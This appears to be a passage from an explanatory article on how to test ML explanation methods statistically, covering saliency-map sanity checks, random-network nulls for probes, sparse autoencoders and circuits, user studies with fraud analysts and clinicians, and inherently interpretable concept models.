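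Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current local explanations being suitable for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses of AI, including those covered by the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer also shows that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. The theorems don't quite support such a broad conclusion. The main negative results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals concern classes with no limit on complexity, whereas every trained tree has a finite depth. The positive results show that an explanation reduces the complexity of the class, but the reduction could be tiny, and the proof for SHAP on trees of depth 20 uses at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, random inputs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation contains, so these results don't show whether SHAP is useful for a typical credit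 model.

Their most practical proposal is to publish a gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this makes the gradient informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, even though the gradient alone is not. The extra information also limits the error in predicting the output from the gradient. If the slope at a case is $g$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then changing the feature by $h$ within the radius changes the output by $gh$, give or take $\beta h^2/2$. With a slope of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.02, five more points of debt must raise the risk score by between 2.25 and 2.75. An applicant could rely on that range without access to the model, as long as someone had verified $\beta$.

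## Testing explanations of a network's internal workings

The explanations so far score a model's inputs, but others point to components inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few elements, called latents, from a large set, in the hope that each latent represents one concept. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that performs a particular task.

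Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms a trained network contains, so false positives are hard to count. But researchers can easily build a computational null, a network that lacks a given mechanism, for instance by giving it random weights. If an explanation method finds the mechanism in this network, the finding is a false positive.

### Saliency maps of random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights. The weights hold what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same when they change can't show what the network learned. The test randomises all layers at once, one layer after another, or a single layer, and compares the maps before and after. A second test compares maps from a network trained on real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. For the loan model, the gradient passes because it is the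 list of weights.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the popular methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights or the training data, although both had scored well on other metrics. Both methods alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and found that the methods that leave the gradient unaltered all responded to the new weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

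*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome also depends on the images. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, because their value is zero. Its map of a white digit on a black background therefore shows the digit for any network. To avoid this, the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, and the researchers saw no reason in the test to prefer either.

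A sound explanation method can therefore fail the test, and passing it proves little. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

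*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the activations over the words. They took the main directions in which these averages varied and correlated each with the sentiment of the sentence. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but testing 20 directions in each of 12 layers would produce 12 such results by chance on average. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg.

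A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This success is real, so correcting for multiple tests would not remove it. A random BERT still gives each word a consistent, if arbitrary, vector. Sentences containing "terrible" therefore have different average vectors from other sentences, and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

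The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | Meaning | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance or a missing correction produced the finding | The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT | More data, intervals, corrections for many tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A straight line fitted to $x^3-x$ over a window where it explains 0% of the variance | Report the remaining error, try another kind of explanation |
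| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour | Ask the network more discriminating questions |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes sentiment | Compare with computational nulls |

### A test against computational nulls

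The paper's appendix turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the explanation method to the trained network and record $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Create $B$ computational nulls, for example by drawing new random weights $B$ times.
4. Apply the whole method to each null, including any training of probes, and record $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
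5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network's score is another draw from the random networks' distribution, so the p-value is valid for any $B$, as in the Interpretability Randomization Test. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. With $B=20$ it is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 random networks are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the trained network scores higher than all of them. For tests on 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks.

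The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with $B=100$ each time:

| Property | Network and data | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 film review sentences | All weights random | Every layer far better than guessing, none significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT, 500 sentences | All weights random | Only the middle layers significantly better |
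| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, place names | Random layers, original word vectors | Final layers significantly better |

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers and the test's power is unknown. Similarly, the researchers warn against concluding that the outer layers lack information about parts of speech. The test measures what the trained layers add, and much of this information is already present in the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers.

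The places experiment shows how much the choice of null matters. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers clearly beat the random ones, which the researchers take as confirmation that the network learns to encode space beyond what the word vectors contain. Beating random layers isn't enough to establish this, because layers that simply copied the word vectors would keep the 45% and beat them too. Testing the claim requires comparing the trained layers with the word vectors.

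### Which null answers which question

The paper lists several kinds of null, and researchers need to match them to their claims:

| Null | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Would the input and the architecture be enough to produce this finding? |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | Do the trained layers do better than random ones given the same word vectors? |
| One block of layers random | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
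| Activations rotated at random | Does the finding depend on individual neurons, or only on the layer as a whole? |
| Partly trained network | Did the mechanism appear late in training? |
| Shuffled labels | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

A test can be useless if it uses the wrong null hypothesis. With enough sentences, a test against shuffled labels would correctly detect information about sentiment in the random BERT's activations. Rotating the activations doesn't help to test an ordinary linear probe either, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

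Comparing a trained network with a random one limits false positives for the claim that training changed the statistic, but even with the right null hypothesis, it doesn't prove a mechanism. A probe for sentiment could be significantly more accurate on the trained network because that network preserves information about words better, without computing sentiment. To show that the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes.

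### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often use a language model to describe and grade them. The model writes a description of a latent from texts in which it is active. It then processes texts with certain words marked, and judges from the description whether the latent is active on those words. The area under the ROC curve for these judgements is an interpretability score for the latent.

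In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on training. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but only one of them also had new word vectors. As a control, they also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent vector.

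Researchers scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, though the difference was larger for the smallest models. The control scored close to chance. The experiment compared averages and didn't formally test for equality, but it shows that a high average score is weak evidence that latents reflect anything the model learned.

Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's responses are spread across words. It is zero for a latent that responds to a single word and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. Some latents in the trained models responded to many words and still had high scores.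 Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the average score misses what makes trained models interesting, not that autoencoders fail on them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. Some of their baselines fixed the directions that the latents represent, or the patterns that activate them, at random values. Another let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or more. Across several autoencoder designs, the baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders:

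| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output in a targeted way | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results cast doubt on the measures, but "random" is too strong a word for the third baseline. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a learned part three quarters as long as the random part, so the baseline's latents could still learn a good deal.

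The researchers also tested four autoencoder designs on activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still find few of the true features.

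### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Researchers find circuits by switching parts of a network off. For example, a language model should complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. To remove a connection, researchers can replace the signal it carries with the signal from a similar prompt that doesn't rule out the lower numbers, such as one where the war starts in 1901. A circuit is faithful if the network still behaves the same when everything outside the circuit is removed in this way.

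Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits for three ideal properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
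- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than most connections from random paths added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from short programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
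| Indirect object (completing "John gave an apple to") | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the example above) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit that lacks the property can still pass if the test has little power. Suppose a circuit counts as equivalent to the full model if it beats the model on 40% to 60% of inputs, and one circuit's true rate is 75%. A test at the 0.05 level would detect that this circuit isn't equivalent only 23% of the time with 20 inputs, but almost always with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

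The null hypothesis of Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit. To reject it at the 0.05 level with 100 random circuits, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. All four are therefore far from arbitrary, even though none passes every ideal test. They also contain unnecessary connections. Removing about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, or about 20% from the indirect object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

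The choice of replacement signals matters as much here as it does for input features. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacements came from a similar prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

All these tests compare a circuit with others in the same network, so they don't show whether the same search would find an equally good circuit in a random network. Testing that requires a computational null. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of this kind is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, and correcting for multiple tests when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

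### How much circuits vary

Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a repeated search would find the same circuit. They studied three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using a family of fast methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. For each task and model, they resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the search each time. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

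| Change to the inputs | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same data | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An index of 0.56 means two circuits with 20 connections each share about 14. The last column isn't a fair comparison because the researchers didn't paraphrase prompts for one of the tasks, and circuits for that task disagreed with one of the Llama models on about three quarters of inputs.

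The choice of method mattered even more. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, two combinations of settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an index of 0.086). For the indirect object task, two circuits with nine and six connections shared one. But nearly all the indirect object circuits in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability may show that the methods found no working circuit, rather than that several good ones exist.

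Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated importance exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's importance across inputs was typically about half the mean. With the fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so connections near the cut-off can easily enter or leave the circuit.

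Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This would expose fragile results, but a method that makes the same mistake every time would still score 1.

### Two components that each suffice

More inputs reduce sampling error, but some ambiguity remains however many there are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

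$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A \text{ or } B$$

The output always equals $X$. If we set either $A$ or $B$ to zero, the other still produces the right output. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are therefore all perfectly faithful. Testing more inputs would not distinguish them, because all three predict correctly for both possible inputs. Removing one component at a time would not distinguish them either, because the output never changes, and a researcher who relied on this test would conclude that neither component matters.

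Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A,B\}$ but leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. The two components play identical roles, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

What does help is to set a component to a value it would not otherwise have. Suppose $X=0$ and we force one component to 1. The full network then outputs 1. A circuit that leaves that component out predicts 0:

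| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Prediction with $A$ forced to 1 | Prediction with $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A\}$ | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $\{A,B\}$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the network throughout. To generalise this, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer certain questions $q$ about the network, and defines its error as

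$$L_\mu(e)=E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $\mu$ specifies how often each question comes up and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest possible error. More data gives a better estimate of $L_\mu$, but it can't separate explanations whose true errors are equal. New questions can. Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as summaries of a function fits questions about ordinary inputs, but the claim that a component performs a certain step is about what happens under intervention.

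In the example, we knew which components to force. In a large network with redundant paths that operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. This difficulty remains even if the network implements one true algorithm, because we would still need evidence to identify it.

The paper goes further and calls non-identifiability the common root of the field's problems, but its evidence for this is incomplete. By the paper's own account, the random BERT result reflects both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Méloux and colleagues also point out that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since sampling noise and approximation errors can produce the same instability.

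### A workflow for internal explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers take these steps, except in exploratory work:

1. Specify the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error.
2. Report the error of the chosen explanation, to show whether this kind of explanation fits at all.
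3. Determine whether the evidence supports only one explanation. If several fit equally well, report them all.
4. Measure how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis choices.
5. Test the result against computational nulls that match the claim.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

In the two-component example, a researcher following the third step would report that either component is enough, rather than naming only the one the software returned. Researchers can still allow only explanations they already favour, but the workflow requires them to disclose that restriction.

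The researchers argue that these checks need not take much computation, because many nulls don't require retraining the network. This is true for probes, which are quick to fit. Autoencoders take longer, because a new one must be trained for each null. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, training one took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so 20 nulls for one layer would take about 240 hours.

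## When an explanation without a guarantee is good enough

Many people who use LIME or SHAP don't need to know how often the method is wrong. A developer looking for a fault in a model wants a few places to start, and can drop a false lead after a quick check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its own statistical framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Defenders of heuristics can add that explanations exist to help people, that proven error rates rest on assumptions nobody can verify, and that tests are slow and easy to abuse.

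### Leads to check later

A heuristic can greatly reduce the computation that later tests need. Suppose a bank's model has 500 features, and an auditor wants to run the Interpretability Randomization Test on one applicant with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level. The test needs at least 9,999 replacement values per feature, or about 5 million model runs in total. If the auditor first uses SHAP to narrow the list to 50 features, the test needs only 999 replacement values per feature, or about 50,000 runs.

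The auditor has to take the 50 features from other applicants' explanations. SHAP gives high scores to unusual values, so a list based on this applicant's own scores would select the features most likely to produce a small p-value by chance. Later tests only remove false positives, so they won't recover a feature that matters if SHAP leaves it out.

The argument also assumes that the leads are better than random ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this for the search for shortcuts, one of the most common reasons to explore a model. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the added signal, they inserted it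 into images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the signal in training. They classified a model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

Attribution maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they often highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it, too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the model that didn't. Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the models that relied on the tag in all three tasks, but it also scored between 0.61 and 0.81 on the models that didn't. No attribution method reliably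 revealed the blurred background.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Only some participants knew which spurious signals to look for. The table gives their median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

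| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown signals. That is slightly too harsh, because among people who hadn't been warned about the signals, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants at most had doubts about the spurious model.

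A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, even an unknown one. Both results can be true, since people may miss information that a statistical measure detects. The experiment with people is more relevant to a developer who reads the maps by eye.

When a developer already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag, the researchers' check is better than any of these methods. The developer can paste the tag onto 100 images and count how many predictions change, which takes 100 runs and measures the reliance directly.

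### Judging explanations by whether they help

Another defence is that an explanation should improve a decision, whatever its error rate. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to calculate the most that anyone could gain:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$R_X$ is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case's features and knows how they relate to the outcome. $R_\varnothing$ is the best average payoff from treating every case alike.

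Suppose a doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds a disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for doing no biopsy. If 30% of patients have the disease, a doctor who never does a biopsy averages 0.5. If the features reveal the disease perfectly, the ideal doctor averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. No explanation can raise the average above 0.65, so if doctors already average 0.64 without one, a study of explanations is hardly worth running.

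An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes it from the features and the prediction, which this person already has and uses perfectly. An explanation can therefore help real people decide only by making that information easier to use, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two such experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 10. Without the random condition, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from LIME. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. They also cite a meta-analysis in which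 explanations didn't significantly improve decisions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about usefulness scores in general, which can also produce false findings without a null or an estimate of uncertainty. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a recent example, describes a system for detecting irregular heartbeats. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that its SHAP-based reports increased their trust in the predictions, and the paper calls the survey results a strong validation. But the cardiologists saw no random or faulty reports for comparison, and greater trust is an improvement only if the predictions are trustworthy.

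### A study of fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most realistic experiments so far, run with an online retailer whose model scores each purchase for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, and human analysts review most of the rest. In the experiment, three of these analysts reviewed real past transactions, about 15% of them fraudulent. They could approve or decline each one, or escalate it to a senior colleague.

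The experiment had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with the top six features from an explanation method. Two other conditions replaced the explanation, one with random features and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The main measure was revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a blocked legitimate purchase as 0.8 times the price, partly because the customer might not return. The times in the table include ten minutes for every escalated transaction.

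| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| Plus TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree models) | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter (another method for tree models) | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| Plus LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| Plus random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Plus irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

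The score made analysts faster, but none of the explanations significantly improved their decisions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 16 and 14 seconds, respectively. With real explanations, analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant features didn't have this effect, so the analysts could tell plausible explanations from bad ones.

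An earlier study with the same analysts and methods had credited explanations with an increase in accuracy, but it used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions and treated both kinds of error as equally serious. This matters because accuracy can rise with little effect on revenue. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, the model's score raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but barely changed lost revenue, because it reduced the number of blocked customers and not the number of missed frauds.

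The study is evidence that explanations didn't help much, but it is weaker evidence that they had no effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for TreeSHAP's effect on the share of fraud caught runs from 27 percentage points worse to 5 better. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last, so practice may explain some of the differences in speed.

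### What recent studies with clinicians add

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers called the evidence methodologically fragile and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

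*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared clinicians who saw only an AI system's predictions of genetic conditions with others who also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses overall. Because clinicians valued the support most when it agreed with them, it is unlikely to correct many of their mistakes.

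There is also evidence in favour of explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that varied whether the AI's advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This design is more informative than a survey about trust, because an explanation that merely made people agree more often would help when the advice was correct and do harm when it was incorrect. However, the review also lists this study among three that linked reliance on AI to over-reliance or similar biases.

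Faulty explanations are another useful control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident and accurate with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

An explanation that helps people in a well-controlled study may still be incorrect. Random highlighting helped people spot fake reviews, but it would be wrong to tell an auditor that the model had relied on the highlighted words. Helping people can be reason enough to use an explanation as a decision aid, but a claim about the model needs separate evidence.

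### Assumptions, cost and thresholds

Poor replacement draws can raise a test's false positive rate far above its nominal level, so the objection that nobody can verify a replacement distribution is partly right. Switching to LIME or SHAP doesn't avoid the problem, because both also run the model on altered inputs, and their users often accept the software's default replacements without looking at them. Someone who runs a test, however, has to name the distribution, so a critic can repeat the test with another one. When two distributions give different p-values, as they did for the refused applicant's debt, the difference shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of distribution.

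Checking some claims about a model doesn't require a distribution over its inputs. For example, a bank can find out whether a model's output for an applicant depends on the last digit of the applicant's phone number by trying all ten digits.

The time needed for testing depends on the model's speed and the number of decisions. A test that needs 50,000 runs takes 50 seconds if each run takes a millisecond, and 14 hours if each takes a second. Fifty seconds is short enough for one disputed loan, but testing a million loans at that speed would take more than a year. The bank could use a heuristic for routine monitoring and save the tests for disputed decisions and a random sample of the rest.

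Critics of significance thresholds point out that analysts can try several versions of a test and report the one that works. With five independent attempts at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Thresholds also separate p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, which are nearly the same evidence. But people who use heuristics can also try five methods or baselines and keep the picture they like, and they have no stated error rate that would show they had broken a rule. Choosing the test in advance and reporting the effect size along with the p-value prevents much of the misuse without giving up the error rate.

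### Models that contain their own explanations

Another option is to build a model whose explanation is part of the calculation. The loan formula is a simple example. For complex inputs, a concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people understand, then predicts from those estimates. A model for knee X-rays might estimate the width of the joint space and the size of any bone spurs, then calculate the risk of arthritis from those two numbers.

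In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. They belong to the team at Guide Labs, which includes Julius Adebayo, the first author of the study on hospital tags. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that labels text with them, and used it to annotate more than a trillion tokens. They then placed a concept module just before the layer that chooses the next word. In simplified form, the score for a word $y$ is

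$$\ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,(v_k\cdot W_y)+u\cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the amount of concept $k$, $v_k$ the direction that represents it, $W_y$ the model's weights for the word, and $u$ everything the named concepts don't capture.

Suppose the word "dose" has a score of 3.0, of which "medicine" contributes 2.0, "law" −0.5 and the remainder 1.5. Setting "medicine" to zero in this layer lowers the score to exactly 1.0. The model itself computes the score by adding these contributions, whereas a LIME explanation only approximates the model. Users can also raise or lower a concept to change the model's behaviour without retraining it.

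The design also reduces the problem of unfamiliar altered inputs, because Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words and so inputs with hidden words are ordinary for it. Blacking out part of a scan, by contrast, may give a classifier an input unlike any in its training data.

Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, adding the concept module reduced performance slightly, the reduction didn't grow with scale, and their measures of interpretability improved. These are the developer's own results, so independent tests of the performance and the explanations would be valuable.

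An exact sum doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If the direction labelled "medicine" is also active on recipes, saying that the model chose "dose" because of medicine may be false even though the arithmetic is right. The amounts $c_k$ come from a large neural network that is as hard to understand as any other, and the remainder $u$ has no label. Users would still need to know how often a concept is active in texts that don't contain it, and how often it is inactive in texts that do.

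People can misinterpret even a fully transparent model. The two-instrument model $x_1 - x_2$, for example, gives weight to a reading that is unrelated to the outcome. Bordt and colleagues discuss generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The curves show how a prediction would respond to a change in a feature, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group when used.

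*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested concept-based models with users. Seeing the concepts improved users' accuracy on the task. Letting users correct the concepts did not improve accuracy significantly (p = 0.27) and could make them trust the model too much.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much evidence a user needs depends on the cost of each error. Let $q$ be the probability that a reported feature is a false positive, $F$ the cost of acting on a false report, and $M$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of $qF$ and ignoring the report has an expected cost of $(1-q)M$, so acting is better when

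$$q < \frac{M}{M+F}$$

Suppose a developer needs ten minutes to check a lead, and overlooking a real fault would waste ten hours. Checking is worthwhile as long as $q$, the probability that the lead is false, is below 600/610, or about 98%. Almost any method that beats random guessing is good enough for this, so the developer doesn't need a precise error rate. For a laboratory that would lose four times as much by pursuing a false marker as by missing a real one, the limit is 20%. A heuristic's error rate could plausibly be above or below that limit, so the laboratory needs to know the rate.

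| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A few minutes on a false lead | A faulty model stays in use | A heuristic that finds planted faults more often than random leads do, then a direct check of each lead |
| Scientific discovery | A wasted experiment or a false publication | A real effect stays undiscovered for longer | A test on real outcomes that limits the false discovery rate, using data that played no part in choosing the features |
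| Auditing a decision | A false accusation | Approval of a model that uses a banned feature | Direct queries or a test on the exact model in use, with a stated minimum effect and known power |
| Explaining a refusal to a customer | Effort spent on a change that doesn't help | The customer never learns what would have helped | A proposed change that the bank has run through the model |

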